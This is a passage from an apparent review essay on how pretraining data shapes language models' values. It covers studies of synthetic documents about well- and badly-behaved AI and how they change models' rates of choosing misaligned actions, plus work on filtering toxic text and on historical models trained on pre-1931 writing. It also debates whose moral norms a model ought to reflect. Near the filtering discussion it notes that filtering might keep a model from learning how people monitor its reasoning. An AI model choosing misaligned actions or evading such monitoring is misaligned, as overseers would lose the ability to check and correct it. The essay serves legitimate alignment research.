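The fall from 40 to 6 percent on the textbook questions is better evidence than the main result, the fall from 45 to 9 percent on the article questions. The researchers had generated thousands of documents about situations like the one in each article question, so the fourth model had been trained on similar material. They generated none for the textbook questions. However, a single model wrote both sets of questions, from writing in the same field.

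The evidence that bad examples make a model worse is weaker. With two options, a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned one half the time, so scores of 45 and 51 percent may reflect no clear tendency more than a bad one. The documents about badly behaved AI also made no difference on the textbook questions. The evidence that filtering helps is stronger because the improvement appeared in both sets of questions.

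Adding 1 percent of text had a larger effect than removing 9 percent. The synthetic documents were a small share of the corpus, but they may have been most of what the fourth model saw about AI systems in such situations. If so, the model still followed the most common pattern in its training text for the role and situation in the prompt. By analogy, though nobody has tested this, an assistant's default answer about moneylending could depend more on how texts describe chatbots handling moral questions than on what most texts say about interest.

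The difference persisted after post-training. When Tice and colleagues put all four models through the same example answers and preference training, and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first model still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time and the fourth 9 percent. Adding the good documents only in mid-training gave most of the benefit. The drawback was a drop of 2 to 4 percentage points in average scores on seven tests of general ability.

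Each model came from a single training run and was far less capable than current commercial systems. Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than acting over a long task, and the post-training was simpler than what leading developers use. The researchers also tried, without success, to use the good documents to prevent a known failure in which a model trained on narrowly unsafe examples starts to misbehave in general.

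### Compassion after further training

A value that a developer adds in mid-training can also fade. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model mid-trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They trained copies of it further on either general requests or programming tasks, using 5,000 example answers for some copies and reinforcement learning with 1,500 prompts for others. The table shows the copies' average scores on 30 English questions from ANIMA, a test of moral reasoning about animals.

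| Further training | From example answers | By reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| General requests | 35.7% | 15.4% |
| Programming | 65.2% | 30.3% |

Without further training, the model scored 60.2 percent. Training on example answers about programming made no significant difference, while training on example answers to general requests lowered the score by about 25 points. Reinforcement learning lowered the score in both cases. The effects of the example answers carried over to questions in other languages, although all the examples were in English. On those questions, the model scored 38.6 percent without further training, 22.9 percent after training on the general requests and 48.6 percent after training on the programming answers.

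The researchers suggest that training for helpfulness changes the parts of the model that its moral reasoning depends on, because it involves giving opinions and judgments, and that training on programming mostly doesn't. They didn't look inside the models to check. They also note that people seldom ask about animals' interests and may not like a chatbot that brings them up, so raters have little reason to reward responses that mention them.

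In one test question, an Australian farmer asks how to manage wild horses that are damaging his land and says he is considering a cull. The model trained on general requests recommended culling and fencing, gave a cost per animal and scored 0. The model trained on programming also listed culling first, but it mentioned the ethical problems and described fertility control and rehoming, and it scored 100. A model therefore scores well by raising the animals' interests when nobody has asked about them. A low score doesn't show that the model has lost the ability to do so, and Seawell and colleagues think the value may be suppressed rather than destroyed.

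There are stronger reasons for caution. The general examples came from a dataset with known errors, and training on them also lowered the model's score on the test's control questions from 56 to 22 percent, so the model may have become worse overall. The study included no third subject, such as mathematics, which could have shown whether programming examples are unusually harmless or general ones unusually damaging. The group that ran the study also created ANIMA, and a single language model marked all the answers.

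A second test, of general moral reasoning, gave unstable results. On the same 67 English scenarios, the programming model led by 25.5 points in one run and 2.8 in another. The paper attributes the gap's disappearance in its multilingual results mainly to poor answers in Hindi, but that can't explain why the lead in English shrank.

The good behaviour of Tice and colleagues' models largely survived later training, while compassion faded in Seawell and colleagues' model after general training. This may be partly because Seawell and colleagues used only 3,000 documents, while Tice and colleagues generated millions. The post-training also differed. Tice's included many examples about safety, whereas Seawell's included none meant to support compassion for animals. Seawell and colleagues conclude that any value missing from the helpfulness data is at risk, which is a broad claim to base on one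 value in one small model.

### Whether removing bad text makes a better model

Many developers remove toxic text because a model trained on abuse tends to produce it. But a model that has rarely seen abuse may be bad at recognising it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre and colleagues, 2023), as summarised in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reported that filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects.

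Li, Chen and colleagues tested whether training on toxic text could make the finished assistant *less* toxic. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0 and 25 percent of each model's training data. They then tried several ways of making each model more polite and used Perspective to score its replies to provocative prompts from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more toxic.

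| Treatment after pretraining | Clean corpus | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| A weak adjustment of the activations | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Before treatment, the model whose training data included 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model. After each treatment it was less toxic, though only slightly when the treatment was example answers. The last treatment shifts the model's activations away from a direction that represents toxicity, much as Yu and colleagues did with moral foundations.

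The proposed explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has independent directions, so some of them must overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues measure the overlap of concept i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. An E of 0 means that the concept's direction is independent of every other, and an E of 1 means that it lies along the same line as another concept's. In a tiny artificial model, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped more with others, and the overlap fell sharply as the researchers added examples. If toxicity shares a direction with, say, frankness, suppressing one will suppress the other. In the language models, simple classifiers could also detect toxicity from the activations slightly better when the corpus had included 4chan.

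The benefit peaked at about 10 percent and then shrank. Adjusting the activations more strongly reduced toxicity to 2.6 but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Perspective was the only measure of toxicity, so any bias it has against particular dialects affects these results. The models were about a seventh the size of those Tice and colleagues trained, and 4chan is an extreme example of bad text.

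These results agree with those of Tice and colleagues on base models, which bad text made worse in both studies. The two studies seem to conflict because Tice and colleagues' filtered model made fewer misaligned choices than their unfiltered one, but most of that comparison concerns base models. After post-training, their model that had received documents about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may have been easier to correct, for the reason Li, Chen and colleagues give. Timing seems to matter too, because some versions that received the bad documents only late in training stayed worse after post-training.

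The content of the text may matter as much as the amount. The documents that helped most in Tice's study often described an AI system considering a harmful action and deciding against it, so the model learned about the action together with the reasons to avoid it. The filtered model had seen hardly any examples of harmful actions or of reasons to avoid them.

Filtering can still be the right choice when the knowledge itself is dangerous. Tice and colleagues cite research in which rigorous filtering left models ignorant of particular technical subjects, and they suggest it might also keep a model from learning how people monitor its reasoning. A developer who removed every defence of debt bondage from the training data could similarly keep a model from learning those arguments. That model might never defend the practice, but it might also fail to recognise a disguised version in an employment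 contract, and it would give a poor answer to a history student who asked how defenders of debt bondage had justified it.

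## Models trained on the writing of the past

A historical model is a language model trained only on text written before a fixed date. Researchers can use such models to test the claim that a modern model has learned every practice in its corpus. Developers can train modern models on the same old books, so if those models had learned every past outlook and could express it on request, a model trained only on old text would add little.

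Historians have another reason to want a model trained only on the writing of the past. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth complain that modern models can't forget. A historian studying the Munich Agreement of 1938 can't forget the war that followed, and neither can a model trained on books about that war. They argue that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight.

### Talkie, Ranke-4B and TypewriterLM

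In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented what they believed was the largest historical model as of April 2026. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. That is about half as much text as Tice and colleagues used for their small research models. The cutoff is based on US copyright law, under which works published by the end of 1930 are in the public domain.

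Every text had to be transcribed from paper, mostly by software that makes many mistakes. In the makers' experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30 percent of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to about 70 percent.

The makers also trained a comparison model on FineWeb, the modern web corpus. This model has the same architecture as Talkie and was trained with the same amount of computing, according to the release notes from talkie-lm, the project's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Talkie does worse than the comparison model on standard tests, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap. The two perform similarly on basic language and arithmetic.

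To turn talkie into a chatbot, its makers needed example answers that no modern person had written. They took these from old reference works with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. One source was *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette*, from 1859.

Ranke-4B, by Göttlich and colleagues, is a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cut-off dates of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes similar models for Polish, reports that the Ranke-4B models were trained on 80 billion tokens of text. Comparing the Ranke-4B models would, in principle, show how a few years of new writing change a model's answers.

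*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English dated between 1700 and 1913.

### How much old text there is

Writing survives from well over two thousand years, but most of the old text that developers can collect in bulk comes from the last two centuries. Luo and colleagues' corpus starts in 1700, but its tokens are concentrated between 1800 and 1900. Nearly 98 percent of the tokens come from books in Harvard's library. Court proceedings from the Old Bailey in London, which record the speech of many people who never wrote a book, supply 39 million tokens, or 0.07 percent. A collection of early English dialogues supplies fewer than a million.

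The text is just as unevenly distributed across languages. *Releasing Common Corpus* (Willison, 2024) describes a public-domain collection of 500 billion words, of which 180 billion are English, 110 billion French and 30 billion German. The Polish corpus of *Wieszcz-XIX* has 3.1 billion words from before 1918. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather more than a trillion tokens of historical text, but a model would learn little more about the thirteenth century from more nineteenth-century newspapers.

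On usury, then, talkie is hardly closer to Aquinas than a modern model is. Aquinas wrote in Latin, so an English corpus would contain his work mainly in translation and in other people's summaries. Most of talkie's training text about lending would come from people who wrote after Bentham.

### What historical models answer

Talkie's makers warn that the model reflects the culture and values of its training texts and can offend users. The most systematic evidence of those values comes from an outside study, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026). The researchers turned twelve questions from old American opinion surveys into unfinished sentences. One described a wife who takes paid work although her husband earns enough for them both, and left blanks for a verdict and a reason. They had talkie and GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model, each complete every sentence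 25 times at a temperature of 1.

The two models gave opposite answers to ten of the twelve questions. Talkie answered that the death penalty for murder was justifiable, on the grounds that no punishment could be too severe for so dreadful a crime. It also answered that marriage between people of different races was unsuccessful, on the grounds that racial differences were hostile to harmony in marriage. On hitting a misbehaving child and on euthanasia, it gave some answers for and some against, so on at least those two questions it reproduced a disagreement rather than a single view.

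The figure of ten out of twelve overstates how much the models differ in general, because Yakura and colleagues chose contested moral questions and ranked some candidate questions by how much public opinion on them had changed. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a side in 94 of its first 300 answers, so the researchers changed the format to make it choose.

It is harder to tell whether talkie's answers reflect public opinion in 1930, because Gallup's polls began only in 1935. Yakura and colleagues compared the answers with the oldest results they could find, some from decades later. Talkie's usual answer matched the majority on five of the eight Gallup questions, while coin tosses would match about four. This is weak evidence that talkie's answers reflect public opinion of the time, though some mismatches could arise because opinion had changed by the time of the poll.

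The twelve questions were part of an experiment in which 240 people in Britain and the United States talked to one of the two models. Those who talked to talkie often pointed out that it endorsed equality in the abstract but not for particular groups. Many writers of the period held both positions, so this inconsistency may be one of the model's more accurate reflections of their writing.

The best-known example from the makers of Ranke-4B is a question about the gravest dangers to peace. The 1913 version's answer is tensions in the Balkans or the ambitions of Austria and Germany, as in newspapers of the time. Göttlich and colleagues say that models of this kind reproduce a period's moral judgments more reliably than prompted modern models, but one answer about foreign policy can't establish that.

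### Which part of the past a model speaks for

A person living in 1930 had opinions formed mostly by recent events. Prediction training doesn't give recent text more weight, because a token from 1830 counts as much as one from 1929. A model trained on text up to 1930 might therefore reflect the views of the 1920s, or some blend of views from all the periods in its training data.

The most direct evidence comes from Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, by an academic who tested talkie before its release. The academic asked 100 separate copies of the chatbot what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. Asked who was president of the United States, talkie sometimes named Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930, and sometimes James Buchanan, who left office in 1861.

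Talkie's predictions mix periods in the same way. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reproduces conversations in which talkie described a 2026 where steamships connect London and New York in ten days. By 1930 liners already crossed the Atlantic in less than a week, so the prediction belongs to an earlier generation. But when someone asked about a second world war, talkie gave an answer that could only come from the 1920s or later. It said that the madness of 1914–1918 had passed, and named China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible flashpoints.

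A predictor that infers its period from the prompt would behave this way. A question about a second world war implies that there has been a first, which rules out most of the corpus. A question about the year 2026 contains no such clue, so the answer can come from any decade with plenty of text. Res Obscura found that the style of a prompt had a similar effect on poetry. Modern wording produced poetry close to that of the 1920s, and archaic wording produced older rhyme schemes, back to the eighteenth century. Attempts to get still older poetry failed, probably for lack of text.

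The chatbot's training may also have made it sound older. Res Obscura observes that the base model has good knowledge of the 1920s, whereas the chatbot's manner comes from books like the etiquette manual of 1859. If so, a small set of example answers changed the model's apparent date even though its corpus stayed the same. Training on a narrower range of years would set the date more reliably, but would leave less text to train on.

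The voices the model takes on are equally lopsided. When Res Obscura asked 70 copies of talkie for their profession, age and home, the personas they described were overwhelmingly male, and a surprising number lived in London. They included physicians, journalists, gentlemen and compositors, who set type for printers. Few such people were poor, and all could read. A farm labourer's view of debt, for example, is about as hard to find in talkie as in its sources. Yakura and colleagues describe the model as an extension of what people wrote and preserved, and warn against treating its answers as what "people in 1930" believed.

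Res Obscura suggests tuning the same base model on different documents, such as the Old Bailey transcripts, so that its style comes from witnesses and accused criminals instead of authors of etiquette books. This might bring out voices that the base model has learned but seldom uses. It would work less well for people whose words make up a fraction of a percent of the corpus, and the answers would still be modeled on how people spoke in front of a judge.

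### Later text and modern judges

A historical model is useful as a comparison only if its training data excludes later writing, which has proved difficult to keep out. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to find anachronistic documents, but talkie still has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The Decoder explains that later text can get in when a library records the wrong date for a book, or when a book from 1925 carries a preface added in 1960.

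Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running journals that the library had dated by their first issue. A volume from the 1960s could therefore be catalogued as a text from before 1913. In an online exchange between vintermann and DGoettlich (2025), DGoettlich, one of Ranke-4B's makers, said that the team drops documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest date when a source gives several. These rules would not catch a journal whose catalogue entry gives a single wrong date and doesn't mark it as doubtful.

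To measure leaks, Luo and colleagues asked several models about 1,744 historical events and used a modern model to mark the answers. The talkie chatbot gave the right year and correct further details for 34.5 percent of events before its cut-off. It almost never did so for later events, though it gave correct details without the right year for about 0.9 percent of them. TypewriterLM's best figures were 6.2 percent for earlier events and 0.6 percent for later ones by the looser standard. The leaks look small, but a model that can't reproduce most of the events in its own corpus would also fail to reproduce most of what leaked into it.

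Luo and colleagues point out that social values from after 1913 could leak into the training data unnoticed. Later facts can be identified by their dates, but no single answer about women's work or race proves that its source was modern. A volume that mentions the Civil Rights Act is likely to contain opinions about it too.

Post-training can also introduce modern influence. After training talkie on etiquette manuals, Levine and colleagues trained it on preferences between its answers, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model from Anthropic, as the judge. The judge's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. They then trained it further on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this inevitably makes its behaviour anachronistic, and report that an earlier, smaller version spoke in bulleted lists after this training.

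Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by accepting only training answers whose words came from a particular old passage, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this". But Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, and a modern model chose which answers were good enough to keep, so the selection can still reflect a modern idea of a good answer even when every word is old.

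It is unclear how far this affects the twelve moral verdicts, because Yakura and colleagues say in one place that their historical model had no instruction tuning and in another that participants used the tuned version. If the verdicts came from the base model, Claude's preferences can't have shaped them.

### Getting a modern model to write as the past did

Historical models would be unnecessary if a modern model could write in the style of a past period when asked. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tested this with books from 1905 to 1914 in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025). They gave GPT-4o a paragraph from such a book, told it the year, and asked it to continue in the same style. GPT-1914, a small historical model trained on books from 1880 to 1914, continued the same paragraphs. The researchers then used a third model, which they had trained to estimate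 when a text was published, to date every continuation.

They compared the estimated dates with those for real passages using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m), where m = ½(p + q)

Here p and q are the two distributions of dates, m is their average, and D is the divergence that also appears in a language model's loss. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical. It was 0.006 for GPT-1914. For GPT-4o it was 0.310 with one example passage in the prompt and 0.350 with twenty, and GPT-4o's estimated dates peaked in the twenty-first century.

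It is surprising that the extra examples didn't help if models infer the source of a prompt, as Xie and colleagues argue, because twenty passages identify a period better than one. But GPT-4o was post-trained as an assistant, which may have given it a style that examples can't change. If so, a modern base model, which Underwood and colleagues did not test, might do better.

Further training worked much better than prompting. After training on about two thousand passages from the period, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, had a divergence of 0.002, slightly lower than the historical model's. Divergence measures only style, so the researchers also tested content. They picked 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One encyclopedia entry was about beriberi, which doctors then often blamed on a fungus and now attribute to a vitamin deficiency. The researchers wrote a question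 for each passage, trained GPT-4o-mini on most of the pairs, and had it answer the remaining questions.

Experts first judged whether individual answers were plausible for a writer in 1914. Another group saw four answers to the same question and tried to pick out the real one.

| Source of the answer | Judged plausible for 1914 | Picked as the real one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 48% | 4% |
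| GPT-4o, prompted | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, after further training | 80% | 30% |
| Text from 1905–1914 | not judged | 56% |

Experts picked the real text almost twice as often as the trained model's, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they chose wrongly in 44 percent of cases, usually by picking the trained model's text. The training used about 200 passages and cost $29.50, while training GPT-1914 from scratch would have cost an estimated $1,440.

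The first task was hard even for experts, who disagreed on a fifth of the answers. They had to decide, for instance, how ethnocentric a plausible answer for 1914 would be. The models are also old now, and Underwood and colleagues tried only a few simple methods. Their claim that a model like GPT-1914 is guaranteed to be free of anachronism looks too strong, given the leaks Luo and colleagues later found.

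Modern models do better on a different test by Luo and colleagues. It adapts HellaSwag, a standard benchmark in which a model chooses the sensible ending for an everyday scene. The researchers selected scenes that would have made sense before 1800, such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude rewrite many of them in the prose of the time.

| Model | Modern wording | Period wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 66.2% | 54.0% |
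| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Talkie, base model | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM, base model | 36.2% | 40.0% |

Both models trained on modern text did worse with the period wording, while TypewriterLM did better. Yet Qwen3-4B, with less than a third of talkie's parameters, did about as well as talkie on the old-fashioned scenes. So a modern model can understand period prose at least as well as a model trained on nothing else, even if it can't write it convincingly. However, the scenes test common sense more than morals, and a modern model wrote the prose in imitation of the period.

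### Old bird names and stored outlooks

Further training can bring out a past outlook even when the training text doesn't express one. In *Weird Generalization*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a modern model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For example, it named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention, and some of its answers expressed attitudes of that period.

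A list of bird names contains nothing about telegraphs or the proper place of women, so the model must have learned about these before it was trained on the list. It probably adopted a nineteenth-century voice because such names are far more common in that century's writing than anywhere else. The training rewarded the model for using the names, and it could do this by answering every question as a writer of that century would. Changing the whole voice may have been easier than learning an exception for birds.

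This is among the best evidence that a modern model stores past outlooks that don't appear in its output by default. It also helps explain why Underwood and colleagues needed so few passages, since their training may mostly have selected a period already represented in the model. But a modern corpus contains both what people wrote in the nineteenth century and what novelists, teachers and encyclopedia editors have written about it since. The telegraph is the kind of thing a modern schoolbook would mention. The bird names could have brought out this later writing as easily as the original, just as the phrase "a blind person" brings out what sighted people write.

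The same doubt applies to an earlier project, *ProgressGym* (2024), which offered a model for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, for research on how AI systems could keep up with moral change. It covers a much wider range than talkie, and its earliest model is the only one discussed here that is meant to represent Aquinas's century. However, *ProgressGym* produced these models by training modern Llama models further on text from each century. The thirteenth-century model therefore started with what Llama had learned from later writing about the Middle Ages, and the less text survives from a century, the more of that later picture is likely to remain.

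Talkie and its twin would allow a better test. Researchers could train the twin on old bird names, or on a few hundred passages from the 1920s, and then ask both models the same moral questions. The most informative questions would be ones where historians know the popular picture of the period is wrong. If the twin gave the same answers as talkie, it would have learned them from the people of the time. If it gave the popular answers instead, a modern model's picture of the nineteenth century would come largely from modern misconceptions.

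## Whose norms a model ought to reflect

Evidence that a model reflects a practice can leave open whether it ought to. Suppose historians showed that talkie's answers matched American opinion in 1930 on every point. Its claim that interracial marriages were unsuccessful would then accurately report a common view, but it would still be bad advice for a couple.

### From "is" to "ought"

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morals moved from describing how things are to claiming how they ought to be, without explaining the step. On the usual reading of his remark, facts alone never imply that anyone ought to do anything. If most texts in a corpus treat charging interest as acceptable, it follows that charging interest is acceptable only if we add a premise such as "whatever most writers accept is acceptable", and we can't establish that premise by counting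 texts.

Each sentence in a corpus that contains the word "ought" is evidence only that somebody held a view, so these sentences don't close the gap between what is and what ought to be. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues call these "perceived oughts" in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026), the journal version of their study of GPT-3's summaries. They treat them as facts about people, which don't by themselves justify any conclusion about what to do. Even a text that recommends following the majority shows only that its writer recommended this.

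The gap became a practical dispute in 2021 over Delphi, a model that researchers led by Liwei Jiang at the Allen Institute for AI built to judge everyday conduct. A user entered a situation, and Delphi returned a verdict such as "it's bad". The researchers trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which pairs descriptions of situations with people's judgments, and described the project in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021).

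In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) objected to the claim that Delphi was a model of descriptive ethics, which records people's moral judgments without endorsing any of them. They argued that giving a verdict on any situation a user enters amounts to telling people what to do, whatever the model's makers intend. Some of Delphi's verdicts also mixed different kinds of "should". Its verdict that drinking soy milk is bad if you are allergic to soy is medical advice, while its verdict that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee is one church's rule.

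Their first charge depends partly on how Delphi worded its answers. "It's rude" is a judgment, whereas "Most American crowd workers would call this rude" is a description that a survey could check. Delphi's makers could have stayed closer to description by naming the people whose judgments the model predicted. The website carried a notice against using the outputs as advice, but "you shouldn't" is advice in ordinary conversation. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a later study of Delphi, cites a related criticism of training methods that try to make language models ethical without stating which values they encode.

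What a model ought to reflect also depends on what "reflect" means. Few people would object to a model having learned the arguments that slaveholders used to defend slavery. There is more room for dispute about whether it should present those arguments on request, and the most room about what it should recommend by default.

### Reflecting every practice

Moral relativists hold that a practice is right or wrong only by the standards of some community, and that there is no higher standard. If they are right, a model that put the banker's rules above the confessor's would impose the banker's standards on people who never accepted them. On their view, the model should answer by the standards of whichever community the question concerns.

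Relativism appeals to people who have noticed how often confident moral beliefs look foolish later. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's remark that a belief nearly everyone holds in one age can become a "palpable" absurdity in the next. But a relativist can't easily use such examples, because calling the earlier belief a mistake means judging it by a standard from outside its own age.

Slavery is the hardest case. Owning people was acceptable by the standards American slaveholders shared, so a relativist model's answer to a slaveholder of 1850 would have to be that he was doing nothing wrong. The relativist can reply that the enslaved people belonged to the same society and rejected the practice. That is true, but it means the society had no single standard, so someone has to decide whose standard the model should use. The rule that everyone ought to respect other communities' practices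 doesn't help, because it is itself a standard for everyone, and relativists deny that any such standard exists.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin's value pluralism better supports a model that expresses many outlooks. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, sets out the pluralist tradition in four claims. There are several basic values, none of which is a form of another. Some of them conflict by nature, as justice and mercy do, so nobody can fully achieve both. No common unit or fixed ranking settles all these conflicts. And truths about values need not fit together into one system. On this view, Aquinas and Bentham could each have been right that the other's rule sacrificed something of value, which was fairness to borrowers in Bentham's case and the freedom to make one's own bargains in Aquinas's. That is a good reason for a model to present both positions when someone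 asks about charging interest.

Under pluralism, a practice can be wrong even if a community accepts it. Johnson and colleagues argue that conflicting values can all be legitimate but not equal, since some may be more coherent, more inclusive or better suited to the circumstances. Queloz adds that people can have good reasons for putting one value first in a particular case even if the values can't be measured in a common unit. A pluralist can therefore condemn slavery as a loss of liberty that no gain to slaveholders could justify.

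Pluralism has no procedure for deciding when a model should present more than one side. A developer who wants a model to present two sides on usury but only one on slavery has to draw the line by judgment, and two pluralists could draw it in different places.

### Reflecting the majority

The democratic case for following the majority's norms starts from the fact that people disagree and nobody has an obvious right to decide for everyone else. Counting each person's view equally gives no one a special say. A company can't claim that its method does the same if its own staff decide what a chatbot tells millions of people.

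This argument doesn't justify following the corpus, because how often a view appears there depends on how many texts express it, not how many people hold it. A developer could fix that by polling a representative sample, but Talat and colleagues have a further objection, which they sum up as "populism without democracy". In a democracy, people debate before they vote, and the losing side can contest the result and try again. Developers who train a model on a fixed set of judgments appeal to the majority's authority without giving anyone a chance to argue back. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility towards Roma people, which a majority hold in some parts of Europe and which a model trained on average judgments could learn.

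In *Justice After Identity*, a draft paper on whether language models could help people think about justice, Neuman (2026) argues that strong public support for a discriminatory policy wouldn't make it just. A supporter of majority rule can agree, and propose frequent polls with protection for minorities. But the majority can't be the only source of the rights that limit it, so this proposal already relies on principles chosen in some other way.

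A different argument is that the majority is likely to be right. It rests on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, the first of the results described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. Suppose an odd number n of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, p is more than one half, and the votes are independent, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is

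P(n) = Σ [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

This probability rises toward 1 as n grows. The table gives it for independent voters who are right 60 or 40 percent of the time, and for voters who share a source of error.

| Number of voters | Independent, each right 60% of the time | Independent, each right 40% of the time | Shared source, each right 60% of the time |
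|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 69% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 70% |
| 1,001 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | 70% |

In the last column, every voter relies on the same handbook. The handbook has a 70 percent chance of being sound, in which case each voter has a 75 percent chance of being right. Otherwise it is misleading, and each voter's chance is 25 percent. A single voter is still right 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60 percent of the time, as in the first case. But the majority of a large group is right only when the handbook is sound, so adding voters cannot raise the majority's reliability above 70 percent.

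The texts in a corpus are more like votes from people who read the same handbook than like independent votes, because their writers went to similar schools, quoted the same authorities and copied from one another. Waight and colleagues found millions of Chinese web documents that shared wording with scripted news or propaganda. A thousand pamphlets repeating one argument for slavery provide little more evidence than the first. If a whole society shares a prejudice, the 40 percent column may apply, and in that column a bigger majority is more likely to be wrong.

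In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that huge groups appear infallible only because of unjustified premises, and that the two premises about voters are in tension. One reason is that people often become more competent by reading and talking to one another, which also spreads the same mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann still defend the weaker conclusion that larger groups are more reliable, which holds even for the readers of the handbook, whose majority improves from 60 to 70 percent.

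Talat and colleagues call it a category error to average moral judgments as if they were guesses about a measurable quantity. They contrast moral questions with a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average came very close to the true figure. Anyone can verify an ox's weight, they argue, but a moral question has no such answer. This may go too far, because there could be moral truths that nobody can measure, and Condorcet's jury theorem requires only that a correct answer exist. But without a way to check answers, it is hard to show that people's chance of being right is above one half. If it is below, the theorem gives a reason to distrust the majority.

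### Following chosen principles

Universalists hold that some moral standards apply to everyone, whatever their community does. A developer who accepts this can write the standards down and train a model to follow them. The model could then condemn slavery even if nine tenths of its training text defended it. Written principles are also much easier for people to read and criticise than a leaning that a model has absorbed from billions of words.

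It is difficult to settle who should choose the principles. Johnson and colleagues note that even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has faced criticism for favouring Western liberal values. A principle can be right even if only some people recognise it, but the fact that its supporters wrote it down doesn't prove that it is right.

To avoid favouring anyone, the American philosopher John Rawls proposed that people imagine choosing their society's principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, race, religion or talents. As Neuman points out, the veil doesn't determine the result by itself. Imagine a society of 100 people choosing between free lending and a cap on interest. Under free lending, 90 people have a welfare of 12 and 10 people in debt have a welfare of 2, for an average of 11. Under the cap, everyone has 9. The economist John Harsanyi assumed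 that someone with an equal chance of being any of these people would pick the higher average, and so would choose free lending. Rawls gave priority to the worst off, which favours the cap. So people have to choose between these two rules before they can use the veil to choose principles.

In practice, developers make many of these choices. Queloz cites a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, and her colleagues as an example of asking raters to prefer answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. He says the paper also informed OpenAI's training on human ratings. In constitutional AI, another method, a model revises its answers according to a written set of principles.

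Aims such as honesty and avoiding harm are too general to settle moral disagreements. Aquinas and Bentham could both have accepted them and still disagreed about whether a loan at interest harms the borrower. A Muslim customer who asks a chatbot for the cheapest mortgage may find it helpful or presumptuous if the chatbot leaves out every loan that charges interest. Johnson and colleagues refer to a call from OpenAI for alignment with plural human values. That aim acknowledges the disagreement, but a developer who adopts it must still decide which values to include and how much weight to give each.

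Neuman lists several ways to correct an unbalanced model, such as adding texts from neglected moral traditions or recruiting a wider range of raters. Anyone who uses them has to decide whether to weight voices equally or by population, expertise, vulnerability or past exclusion. He concludes that no answer is neutral, and that reweighting a model means doing political philosophy.

A developer could avoid choosing norms for everyone by letting each user choose. Queloz discusses proposals to train a moral adviser on its user's values, so that it helps her act consistently with them. This respects disagreement better than any single set of principles. But such an adviser would help a loan shark act on his values as much as it would help his victim act on hers, so its developer would probably want to set limits, and would have to choose those for everyone.

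### Whether a model can fill gaps in morality

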